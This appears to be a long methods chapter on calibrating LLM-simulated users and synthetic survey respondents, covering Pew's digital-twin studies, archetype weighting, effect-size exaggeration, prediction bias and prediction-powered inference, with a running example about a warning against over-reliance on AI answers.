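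Suppose $k$ could be anywhere from 60% to 90% and $v$ from 50% to 90%. If the team requires only that over-reliance be within 2 points of 44%, it keeps about 12% of the draws, and $k$ still ranges from 60% to 90%. If checking must also be within 2 points of 70%, the team keeps only 2% of the draws, but $k$ narrows to between 75% and 85%. Each extra feature narrows the estimate but discards more runs, which is a problem when one run takes thousands of calls to a language model.

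*History matching* needs fewer runs because it only rules settings out. The team runs the simulation at a few hundred settings spread over the whole range and fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the output at all the others. It then computes an implausibility score for each setting:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{\bigl|m^{\text{human}} - \hat m^{\text{sim}}(\theta)\bigr|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{human}} + V_{\text{emulator}} + V_{\text{model}}}}.$$

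The denominator combines the uncertainty in the human figure, the uncertainty in the emulator's prediction, and the expected error of the model itself. If these have standard deviations of 2.5, 1 and 3 points, the denominator is about 4 points. The usual cut-off is 3, so the team discards a setting that gives over-reliance of 28%, which scores 4.0, and keeps one that gives 35%, which scores 2.2. The team then runs more simulations among the remaining settings and repeats the process. If no setting survives, the rules are probably wrong. The method of moments would not have revealed this, because it would still have returned a "best" setting.

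All three methods are best suited to numerical parameters. An emulator can estimate what happens between checking rates of 70% and 80%, but there is no midpoint between two wordings of a prompt, so the team has to run each wording as a separate candidate.

### When several settings fit equally well

A team that finds many good settings should keep them all and test the intervention under each. For example, a warning strong enough to get every user to check would leave over-reliance at $1 - k$. If the team had matched only the 44%, this value would range from 10% to 40% across the settings it kept. Matching the checking rate as well would narrow the range to between 15% and 25%. Reporting only the best setting would hide the range in both cases. The next thing to measure is whatever differs most across the remaining settings.

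The choice of language model raises the same problem. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) describes two simulations of one survey by Pew, a US polling organisation. Each simulated the same 6,700 adults. The average error was 11.4 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 13.3 with GPT-5.1, but the two simulated publics had little in common:

| Statement or view | Real adults | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
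|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Republicans in Congress must support Trump's policies | 38% | 19% | 73% |

Opus did slightly better on average, but that would be a poor reason to trust it on whether the country's problems have clear solutions. If two models fit the features behind the team's claim about equally well but differ on the warning, the simulation hasn't settled the question.

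### Why archetype weights matter

Even if every archetype behaves correctly, the simulation can still give the wrong answer because it contains them in the wrong proportions. Suppose trusting users heed the warning and their over-reliance falls by 12 points, while sceptical and hurried users read a missing warning as a sign that the answer is right, and theirs rises by 2 and 6 points. The overall effect is

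$$\Delta = \sum_a w_a \Delta_a,$$

where $w_a$ is the share of archetype $a$ and $\Delta_a$ is the effect on it.

| Archetype | Effect on over-reliance | Equal weights | Real shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | −12 points | 33.3% | 15% |
| Sceptical | +2 points | 33.3% | 25% |
| Hurried | +6 points | 33.3% | 60% |
| **All users** | | **−1.3 points** | **+2.3 points** |

The warning seems to help a little with equal weights, which modellers often choose for lack of anything better, but it does harm when each group is weighted by its real share of users. If the ratio of sceptical to hurried users stays the same, the warning helps only when more than about 29% of users are trusting.

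Measuring the shares takes fairly little data. If the company classified 50 randomly chosen users and found these shares, the 95% interval for the overall effect would run from about 0.6 to 4.0 points, which excludes zero. This interval assumes that the three simulated effects are correct, and they may not be. The company also has to classify real users by the same rule that defines the archetypes in the simulation. If "hurried" means leaving within ten seconds in the simulation, a survey that asks people whether they feel rushed measures something else.

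The right weights also depend on whether the claim averages over users, as the shares above do, or over wrong answers. If trusting users ask so many questions that each gets five times as many wrong answers as anyone else, they receive 47% of all wrong answers, and the warning lowers over-reliance by 3.1 points after all.

### Why matching age, sex and education is not enough

Teams more often weight a synthetic population by demographics, because census figures are free. But matching each trait separately doesn't match their combinations. Suppose half of the users are over 50 and half have no degree, and the warning cuts over-reliance by 12 points among people who are both but does nothing for anyone else. If the simulation draws age and education independently, a quarter of its users are in that group and the overall effect is −3 points. If 40% of real users are in that group, the real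 effect is −4.8 points, even though both populations match the census on age and education. Raking, a common weighting method that adjusts one trait at a time until all the totals are right, would not help, because it takes the association between traits from the starting sample.

Chidichimo and colleagues show the size of this problem with two programs that contain no language model. Both imitate answers to a personality questionnaire, and both reproduce the answers to each question so closely that comparing them one question at a time would not tell them apart. One program draws every answer separately, and its correlations between personality traits are off by 0.17 on average. The other approximates the relationships between questions, and its correlations are off by 0.04.

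Matching every combination of age, sex and education would still leave out the traits that drive behaviour with AI. Two 35-year-old women with the same degree may treat a chatbot's answer differently. If a simulation assigns the three archetypes in equal numbers within every demographic group, any demographic weighting will leave each archetype at a third of the population and the result at −1.3 points. The company can get a closer match by weighting on behaviour it can observe, such as how often users open a source or how long they look at an answer.

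### Pew's digital twins

Pew's study tested how well a simulation performs when its population is correct, by making each simulated respondent the digital twin of a real one. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes replicating three survey waves from January, March and April 2026, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 panelists respectively. Each twin received its panelist's demographics, voting record and religious attendance, along with 71 answers from an earlier survey about politics and values. GPT-5.1 also wrote a short "expert reflection" on each person for the prompt. The twin then answered the survey one question at a time, with its previous answers in view. The questions and answer options appeared in the same order and language, English or Spanish, as they had for the panelist. Pew could also apply its ordinary survey weights, so the simulated sample matched the US public as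 closely as the real one did.

The twins, running on Claude Opus 4.6, still did badly. *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports an average error of 12 percentage points over the three waves. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins were off by more than 15 points on about 28% of nearly 300 questions. Pew had used the January wave to try out configurations, which should have reduced the error on that wave, but it was still 11.4 points. The method seems to have been about as inaccurate on the wave it was tuned on as on the new ones.

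The simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others, and Smith singles out Republicans and Black adults. When asked about US strikes on Iran, 93% of simulated Republicans approved, compared with 67% of real ones, while the figures for Democrats matched at 9%. A product team that saw only the overall approval figures, 48% simulated and 36% real, would not know that the whole error came from the simulated Republicans.

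The twins' opinions were also much less diverse than the public's. Pew Research Center found that 98% of twins, but only 42% of real adults, said China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries. For 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the real panelists. Reported behaviour also varied less among the twins, only 1% of whom said they had visited ten or more countries, compared with 13% of adults. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that, on opinion questions that offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and twins only 4%, although the twins' instructions said that not knowing was realistic.

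For safety testing, leaving out small groups of unusual users may matter more than the average error. If harm comes mainly from the 2% of users who follow medical advice without checking it, a simulated population that lacks them will miss most of the harm.

Pew's own work depends on polling people. It used twins to see where the simulation fails, while acknowledging that asking a model directly for the public's percentages is generally more accurate. Opus 4.6 has since had several successors. The surveys asked for opinions, so a 12-point error on them is not an estimate of the error in simulating how people use an assistant.

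### Interviews and training on human answers

The best results for digital twins come from the latest version of the two-hour interview study by Park and colleagues. The twins ran on the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and answered 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. The researchers compared each answer with the person's own. They also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, because a twin can't be expected to match a person's answers more often than that person repeats them.

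| What made the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| Decision trees, trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Small language model, trained on other people's answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

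The twins with both sources closed about two thirds of the gap between always predicting the most common answer and matching people's own consistency. They also closed 57% of the gap between the spread of the demographic twins' answers and the spread of real people's answers.

The decision trees, an ordinary statistical method that uses no language model, matched the best prompted twins. However, they needed other participants' answers to the same question they were predicting. If the company already has human data on the behaviour in its claim, a simple statistical model may do as well as a population of twins. The twins have an advantage on questions that nobody has asked people yet.

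The gains did not extend to five economic games with money at stake, where twins with interviews and surveys were no more accurate than twins with demographics only. Accepting or checking an AI's answer is also a choice with consequences, so these games may be the better guide to over-reliance.

Other studies found less benefit from rich records. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the two on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, these twins scored 0.748, and twins with only demographics scored 0.746. The detailed records helped somewhat in telling people apart, raising the average correlation between twin and person from 0.145 to 0.197. For a population average, the twins were typically off by about a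 third of a standard deviation. A random sample of about ten people would be as accurate, so a human pilot study of 50 should be considerably more accurate.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults for an hour each and then predict their choices in 25 moral dilemmas. The model got 40.0% right with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person, while guessing the majority answer got 40.7%. A second model reviewed the errors and found that in 85% of them, nothing in the transcript favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

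Su and colleagues' finding suggests how to reconcile these results. Park and colleagues gave twins answers from the same survey as the target questions, with overlapping items removed, whereas Peng and colleagues took their target questions from entirely new studies. A record seems to help when it contains something close to the behaviour in question. A two-hour life story may be of very little help in predicting whether someone opens the source under a chatbot's answer. Watching that person use a chatbot for ten minutes could well be more useful, though none of these studies tested that.

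### Eleven tests for a synthetic population

A population can match people in one respect and fail in another, and the *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, from September 2026, measures how often this happens. Chidichimo and colleagues compared nine language models with twenty sources of human data. Their eleven tests fall into three groups:

- Internal validity covers how people respond to the survey itself, for example when a question comes up twice, in other words or with its options reversed.
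- Construct validity covers whether answers hang together as they do in people, so that a questionnaire still measures distinct traits.
- External validity covers the distribution of answers, differences between groups and individuals, responses to experiments, and the structure behind the answers.

Most of the models were too consistent. People gave the same answer to a repeated personality question about 73% of the time, and seven of the nine models did so more often, with Gemma at 99%. When the researchers reworded a question, people's answers agreed about 85% of the time, but eight models never changed their answer. In another study, people said how strongly they would believe a claim if different shares of scientists, from 50% to 99%, agreed with it. In about 48% of cases, a person's belief fell at some point as agreement rose, which never happened with any model.

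No model was best on every test. Qwen came closest to the real distribution of answers on one personality questionnaire, but in another dataset it endorsed opposite statements about itself 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people. So a team can't pick the model with the best-matching averages and assume it will also match people on the other tests. It can, however, add some of these tests to the features it fits. For example, if some real users follow a warning one day and ignore the same warning the next, the simulation should match the share who do so.

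The human data are public, so the models' training data may have included some of them, and the researchers do not claim that the results carry over to new studies. They also work for a company that sells synthetic research, although the many failures on their scorecard do little to promote it.

### Groups with little data

Simulations are often least accurate for the groups with the fewest people to calibrate them on. Chidichimo and colleagues reported most figures only when they had at least 30 people. In one experiment, only one of 400 combinations of question and demographic group met their requirements, and in another none did. The dialect gap that Seshadri and colleagues found among people over 55 is based partly on 22 participants, whose success rate of 33% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

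The best remedy is to recruit more people from the group and weight them back down afterwards, as Pew did when it kept every Asian panelist in its January subsample. When that isn't possible, the analyst can pull the group's estimate towards the overall figure:

$$\hat p_g = \bar p + \lambda\,(p_g - \bar p), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_g^2}.$$

Here $p_g$ is the group's observed rate, $\bar p$ is the overall rate, $s_g$ is the standard error of the group's rate, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Suppose 12 of 20 users over 70 accept a wrong answer, compared with 44% of all users, and $\tau$ is 8 points. Then $s_g$ is about 11 points, $\lambda$ is 0.35, and the estimate for the group is about 50% instead of the observed 60%.

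This reduces the average error across many groups, but it can hide a real problem in one of them. If users over 70 really accept 60% of wrong answers, the calibrated simulation understates the risk to them. For a decision that could harm this group, the team should also run the simulation at 60% and at the top of the interval, or say that it lacks adequate evidence for the group.

### When people change

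A calibrated simulation describes people as they were when the human data was collected. In Pew's surveys, approval of Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but approval among the simulated twins was 46% both times. Real approval was last that high in early 2025, at the start of his term. The twins' profiles contained no information about how people had changed their minds since then.

Habits with AI may change faster than political views, since people are still learning what these systems get wrong. Suppose the company fits its simulation to the first days after a warning appears, when checking rises from 75% to 90% and over-reliance falls by 12 points. If half of the extra checking disappears every four weeks, the average reduction in over-reliance across three months is only 4.8 points. Because the claim was about three months, the human data have to cover a long enough period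 to show the decline.

The shares of the archetypes can also change over time. A product that begins with curious early adopters may later reach people whose employers require them to use it, many of whom will be in a hurry. The company can recompute the shares from its logs every month without running a new study. In the example above, it would want to know when the share of trusting users approached 29%, where the warning's effect changes sign.

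Developer updates can also change the language model behind the simulated users. The two versions of Pew's January survey show that different models can produce different simulated populations from the same profiles, so the team should record the exact model version it calibrated and repeat the held-out test before using another.

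## What simulated effect sizes can and cannot show

Calibration fits a simulated population to what people already do, but the manager's claim is about what a warning would change. A simulation that matches current behaviour can still predict that change wrongly. Several research groups have compared simulated effects with real ones across hundreds of experiments, and found that simulations often rank effects in roughly the right order but get their sizes badly wrong.

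### The best evidence in favour

The strongest favourable results so far come from *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, which Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in July 2026. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a report in the German newspaper *taz*, the researchers gave GPT-4 each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants listing their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview. They then compared the simulated answers across conditions, as they would with answers from real participants.

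The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 over 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the model's training data ended, so memorisation does not explain it. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between language models and people, in which only this project compared a model's predictions on new scenarios with human predictions.

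The simulated effect sizes were much less accurate. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary that the effects GPT-4 predicted were about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimate effect sizes, taz reports, and combining their forecasts with GPT-4's was more accurate than using either alone.

A high correlation is compatible with this error because correlation ignores scale. Suppose five warnings really lower over-reliance by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 percentage points, and a simulation predicts 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a platform for rerunning published experiments on language models, therefore score effect sizes with Lin's concordance correlation:

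$$\rho_c = \frac{2 s_{xy}}{s_x^2 + s_y^2 + (\bar x - \bar y)^2}.$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the covariance between real and simulated effects, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are their variances, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. The score is 1 only if every simulated effect equals the real one. For the five warnings it is 0.42.

Halving the simulated 12-point drop in over-reliance to 6 points probably gives a better estimate for a text-based survey experiment in the United States. But the factor of two is an average over experiments of that kind, and the errors are very different for other tasks.

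GPT-4's correlations were also lower in a further 15 megastudies, with 606 effects, than in the 70 survey experiments, although they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many interventions against the same outcome at once, and this set included field experiments.

The drop may be partly because the interventions are more alike. Suppose each rescaled prediction equals the real effect plus a random error. If real effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, a correlation of 0.85 implies errors with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. Among interventions whose real effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.47. A product team usually compares several versions of one idea, so it should expect a correlation closer to the megastudy results than to 0.85.

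Field experiments measure what people do rather than what they say in a survey. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose the likely outcome of 319 field experiments and was right about 78% of the time. It was less accurate on experiments involving gender and those set outside the West. GPT-4 made these forecasts without simulating any users, so a team that only needs the direction of an effect could do the same for a fraction of the cost of simulating 10,000 users.

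### Too many significant results

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, used a different measure of success, counting an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and in the original direction. They took 156 experiments from 50 articles in psychology and management journals. In each one, participants read a scenario and responded to it. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 each supplied as many responses as the original study had participants.

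By this measure, the models reproduced 73% to 81% of the significant main effects but also produced significant results for 68% to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people. Even with the most favourable pairing, 81% and 68%, a significant simulated result multiplies the odds of a real effect by only 1.2. Such a result would raise a team's estimate that its warning works from 50% to 54%.

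Cui and colleagues offer a partial defence. Language models don't get tired or distracted, so they might reveal real effects that were lost in the noise of human answers. Some of the non-significant human results are surely misses of this kind. Liu and colleagues allow for them by scoring the probability that people and simulation agree on whether an effect exists:

$$A = \pi_h \pi_a + (1 - \pi_h)(1 - \pi_a),$$

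where $\pi_h$ is the probability of an effect given the human data and $\pi_a$ is the same for the simulated data. If the human data are ambiguous, so that $\pi_h$ is 0.5, the score is 0.5 whatever the simulation shows. Even so, a simulation that finds an effect nearly every time gives the team no reason to prefer one idea to another.

These results can be reconciled with those from *Nature*. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared the sizes of effects, so a large predicted effect counted for more than a small one. A significance test shows only whether an effect is distinguishable from zero, and in a simulation it almost always is. A team should therefore compare the size of a simulated effect with the sizes of other simulated effects, and ignore the p-value.

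Cui and colleagues also had to adapt the prompts for 35% of the studies. In pilot runs, the models sometimes ignored the part of the scenario that differed between conditions, so the researchers rewrote the prompt to make that part stand out. Studies without such changes did about as well, so the rewriting doesn't account for the overall success rate. In a test of a warning, however, such rewriting would be a serious mistake. One of the main reasons warnings fail is that people don't notice them, and editing the prompt until every simulated user notices the warning rules out that failure.

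Interactions were harder to reproduce than main effects. In an interaction, the size of an effect depends on something else, as when a warning helps trusting users more than hurried ones. Cui and colleagues' models reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), which covers experiments on media effects, reports that 76% of main effects (84 of 111) and 27% of interactions (6 of 22) were reproduced. Interactions also replicate less often with people, so the gap is not entirely due to the models. But a team that uses a simulation to decide which users should see a warning is relying on such an interaction.

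Simulations are also less reliable for effects involving race. GPT-4 reproduced 77% of main effects in studies without race variables, but only 42% in studies with them. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because developers have trained the models to give socially desirable answers.

Their sample also leaves out much of what matters in a test of an AI assistant. They excluded experiments that observed behaviour, followed people over time or had them interact in groups, because a language model reading a scenario can't take part in those.

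### Ten thousand runs are not ten thousand people

Simulated effects look even larger when researchers express them in standard deviations, because simulated answers usually vary less than real ones. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a warning raises people's average rating of their willingness to check an answer by 0.20, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Then *d* is 0.20, which is small. If a simulation gives a rise of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.4, *d* is 0.75, nearly four times as large.

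Most of that exaggeration comes from the simulation's smaller standard deviation, which multiplies *d* by 2.5. The simulated raw difference is only 1.5 times the human one, and even if it had been correct, *d* would have been 0.50. Cui and colleagues report standardised effects two to three times the human ones, and an unknown part of that excess must have the same cause. A team can avoid this part of the problem by reporting differences in raw units, such as percentage points.

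Now suppose the team runs the simulation 10,000 times in each condition. The standard error of the difference is

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{10{,}000}} = 0.0057,$$

so the simulated effect is about 53 standard errors from zero. In a human experiment, a result like that would settle the matter.

Additional runs show only what this model does with this prompt. A new human participant has a different history and personality and might react to the warning in a way nobody else has, whereas a new run samples the same model again. Cui and colleagues write that most of the variation between runs is statistical variation around a central tendency that training has fixed.

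We can work out roughly how many people the runs are worth. Let $b$ be the typical error of the simulation's effects, which the team has to learn from past comparisons with people, and let $\sigma$ be the human standard deviation. A human experiment has a standard error of $b$ when each group contains

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}$$

people. If $b$ is 0.10 and $\sigma$ is 1.0, then $n$ is 200. The 10,000 runs per condition are therefore worth about 200 people per condition, and a million runs would be worth about the same. Measured against an error of 0.10, the simulated effect is 3 standard errors from zero instead of 53. A team with no past comparisons doesn't know $b$, so it can't say whether its simulation is worth 200 people or five.

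### How accurate predictions produce a wrong effect

A simulation that predicts individual users well may still get the effect wrong, because the accuracy of the effect depends on whether the simulation's errors differ between the conditions.

A simulation can predict most users' choices correctly and still get the effect size wrong. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 real users each get one wrong answer, 500 of them with a warning. Without the warning, 200 accept the answer (40%), and with it 170 do (34%), so the real effect is −6 percentage points. A simulation predicts each user's choice and is right for 90% of users in both groups. In the group without the warning, its 50 mistakes are evenly split between predicting acceptance and predicting rejection, so it still gives 40%. In the group with the warning, all 50 mistakes are users it predicted would reject the answer but who accepted it.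 The simulation therefore gives 120 acceptances (24%) and an effect of −16 points.

In general, let $Z$ be 1 for users who see the warning and 0 for the others, let $Y$ be the real outcome and $\hat Y$ the simulated one, and let $\varepsilon = \hat Y - Y$ be the error. An analyst who regresses the simulated outcome on $Z$ gets

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, \hat Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, Y)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

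The first term on the right is the real effect and the second is the bias. With two groups, the bias is the difference in average error between them, which is −10 points in the example. High accuracy limits the size of the bias, but a 10-point bias is too large for the estimate to be useful when the real effect is only 6 points.

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024), who used predicted labels that were 90% accurate instead of human labels. Their regression estimate was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. With more data, the intervals would have contained it even less often. Coverage of 40% corresponds to a bias of about 2.2 standard errors. Quadrupling the sample halves the standard error but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias becomes 4.4 standard errors and the intervals contain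 the true value less than 1% of the time.

Work by Ludwig and colleagues (2025), which Hullman and colleagues summarise, sets out two conditions under which simulated answers can simply replace human ones.

The first is *no training leakage*, meaning that the model was not trained on the scenarios. The team therefore needs a model with documented training data, or scenarios newer than the data. The company can avoid this requirement by listing every variant it might use, say 6 wordings in 4 positions on 10 topics, or 240 in all, and testing a random sample of them with people. It uses half of the sample to choose the best prompt and the other half to measure the error. The measured error is a fair estimate for all 240 variants, even if the model has memorised some of them, but it doesn't apply to variants not on the list.

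The second condition is that simulated answers preserve the *moment conditions*, the population averages that define the quantity the team wants to estimate. For an acceptance rate, the simulation's average error must be zero. For the difference between two groups, its average error must be the same in both. In the 90% example, the simulation breaks this condition even without leakage.

The second condition is harder to meet because the team can check it only by observing real users in both groups. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could be confident that it held would no longer need the simulation. Methods such as prediction-powered inference use a human sample to remove the bias instead of assuming there is none.

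### A human reliance study repeated with language models

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, October 2026) is the closest published test of the company's problem. It compares language models with people in an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. In that experiment, 50 people saw a question and the beginning of an AI agent's answer, which sounded certain, moderately sure or unsure, and decided whether to rely on the agent or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered college mathematics, abstract algebra, philosophy, world religion and law.

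Wang and Hu gave the same questions to four open models and measured the probability that each would choose to rely on the agent. They were mainly interested in domain effects, the differences in reliance between two topics when the agent sounds equally sure. These effects were small in people, averaging 4.6 percentage points, so predicting no difference would be off by 4.6 points on average. Repeating the human study with 50 new people would have an expected error of 3.5 points. Mistral Small, the best of the four models, was off by 8.3 points, which is worse than predicting no difference.

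The models' reliance rates were further off, by an average of 22.5 points for Mistral Small and 30.9 for Qwen 72B. The table shows some of the results.

| Reliance on the agent | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, agent sounds certain | 90.1% | 43.2% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics, agent sounds unsure | 14.6% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Law, agent sounds certain | 83.3% | 33.4% | 1.8% |
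| Law, agent sounds unsure | 7.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| **Effect of certainty, in mathematics** | **75.5 points** | **29.7 points** | **54.3 points** |
| **Effect of certainty, in law** | **76.0 points** | **26.1 points** | **1.8 points** |
| **Mathematics minus law, agent certain** | **6.8 points** | **9.8 points** | **53.4 points** |

Mistral Small's error, for example, varied with the treatment. In mathematics, it was almost exactly right when the agent sounded unsure and 47 points too low when the agent sounded certain, so it missed more than half of the effect of certainty. Qwen 72B exaggerated the difference between mathematics and law nearly eightfold, yet in law it missed almost the whole effect of certainty. Halving Qwen 72B's effects, as the results from *Nature* might suggest, would reduce the exaggeration but make the underestimate in law even worse.

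Attempts to make the simulated users more varied didn't solve the problem. When Wang and Hu gave another model, Phi-3.5 mini, eight personas that differed in habits such as checking answers, its average error in reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its domain-effect error rose from 10.3 to 17.2. A team that calibrated on reliance rates alone would have seen only the improvement.

The simulations seemed to reproduce the order of the conditions better. Across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, the rank correlation between Qwen 72B and people was 0.87. But much of that correlation comes from people relying more on an agent that sounds certain, which is predictable without a simulation. Differences between subjects are a more demanding test. The human data established a direction for only 8 of 30 comparisons, all between mathematics or algebra and one of the other subjects.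 Qwen 7B got the direction right in seven of the eight, and the other three models in four or five. In a separate test in which models stated their decisions, Mistral 7B showed a clear difference in five comparisons where the human direction was also clear, and all five were in the wrong direction. Wang and Hu conclude that the study doesn't support using these models even to screen for the direction of an effect.

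That conclusion applies to small and fairly old models. The largest had 72 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form. Wang and Hu tested no leading commercial model, and a current model might do much better. The human data are also limited, since they cover 50 people and don't record their individual choices.

Newer or larger models may not simulate people better. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports on a study by Binz and colleagues that used records of about 208,000 participants in behavioural experiments. In three families of open models, the versions trained only to predict text predicted people's answers better than the assistants built from them. The text-only versions improved with each generation of Qwen, but the assistants fell further behind. Liu and colleagues reran 12 classic experiments with ten models and found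 that larger models did not reliably agree better with people. The team should test its chosen model on a known effect first.

### When a ranking is safe

La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) applies the results from *Nature* to Spanish elections. A party could reasonably ask a language model which of two slogans will get a stronger reaction, but it could not use the answer to predict a provincial seat that depends on a few votes, because a simulated effect twice the size of the real one would make the forecast useless.

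Even the choice between two warnings is reliable only if their real effects differ enough. In the earlier simulation, the rescaled predictions have random errors of about 1.9 points. If one warning lowers over-reliance by 4 points more than another in reality, the simulation will rank them correctly more than 90% of the time. If the real difference is 1 point, the ranking will be correct about 65% of the time. The team sees only the simulated difference, so it needs a record of past errors to tell these cases apart.

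Some rankings are safer than this calculation suggests, because errors that two designs share cancel out. If two warnings have the same length and position and differ only in wording, simulated users who read every warning too carefully probably overstate both effects by similar amounts, so the better wording still ranks higher. The errors don't cancel when a line of grey text is compared with a pop-up, because the pop-up's main advantage is that people notice it. Simulated users who always notice the grey text would see no advantage in the pop-up, and might rank it lower because its wording is more abrupt.

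*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) found a difference of this kind in a study of workload. People use the NASA Task Load Index to rate, from 0 to 100, how demanding a task was in six respects, including effort and frustration. The researchers had 162 people write emails, shop on a mock website or talk to an AI agent, and asked a language model to predict their ratings. Each person did three versions of the task: a baseline, one that was harder in itself, and one with an extraneous burden, such as a badly designed page. Predictions were closest when the model had a human persona and carried out the task. But people and the model responded to different sources of workload.

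Such a difference can reverse a ranking even when the predictions are fairly good on average. Suppose people find a complicated form on a clean page less tiring than a simple form on a cluttered one, rating their fatigue at 40 and 55. A model that underestimates the effect of clutter and overestimates the effect of complexity might predict 50 and 45. Each prediction is off by only 10 points, yet the team would choose the wrong page. Kuo and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to improve a design before people test it, and don't propose replacing user studies.

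A simulated ranking is reasonably safe for the company to use if the designs differ mainly in the meaning of their text, the gap is large compared with the simulation's past errors, and the order stays the same with another model and other prompts. It is unsafe when the designs compete for attention, require effort from users or depend on what users don't know. A warning about wrong answers does all three to some degree, so the team can use simulation to choose the wording but shouldn't use it to decide where the warning goes or whether to have one.

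### Choosing designs for a human test

Even a mediocre ranking is useful if a human test follows. Suppose the team has twelve warnings and can afford to test only a few of them with people. If real and simulated effects follow normal distributions with correlation $r$, the warning that ranks first in simulation is better than a randomly chosen one by an average of

$$r \times m_k \times \sigma_t,$$

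where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the real effects and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, which is 1.63 for twelve. With $\sigma_t$ at 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, the gain is 1.6 points. A perfect simulation would gain 3.3. So a simulation that is wrong about many individual pairs still captures half of the possible benefit.

The winner's simulated score will overstate its real effect. In this example, even after the team has removed the average exaggeration, the top warning will look about 6.5 points better than the average warning but will really be 1.6 points better. It came first partly because its random error was favourable, and the more designs the team simulates, the more luck the winner is likely to have had.

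This matters when the team decides how many people to recruit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a two-group experiment needs about $16/d^2$ people per group. If the team trusts the simulated *d* of 0.75, it will recruit about 28 people per group. If the real *d* is 0.20, that experiment has only about an 11% chance of detecting the effect, and the team may drop a warning that works. Halving the simulated *d* first would lead the team to recruit about 114 people per group, which still gives only about a one in three chance. An 80% chance requires about 400 per group. The team should base the sample size on the smallest effect worth having, which it can decide without a simulation.

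It should also include one or two warnings chosen at random from those that ranked low in the simulation. Including them gives the team a first estimate of how well its simulation ranks designs, which it can use to choose the next set of warnings.

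## Correcting simulated estimates with a human sample

A team that has results from some real users can use them to statistically correct its simulated estimates. This doesn't require the demanding conditions that must hold for simulated answers to replace human ones without correction.

Suppose the company wants to know how often users complete a task with its assistant. It runs 10,000 simulated users, each with a randomly drawn profile and task, and 75% succeed. It then recruits 200 real users, gives each a task drawn the same way, and has a simulated user with the same profile attempt the same task. In these 200 pairs, 74% of the simulated users succeed and 52% of the real ones do.

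### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known correction is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its original form has three steps:

1. Average the outcomes of all the simulated runs, which gives 75%.
2. Measure the simulation's error on the paired cases. Here it overstates success by 74 − 52 = 22 percentage points.
3. Subtract the error, which gives a corrected rate of 53%.

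A later version adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the simulation counts. Hullman and colleagues write it as a human average plus an adjustment:

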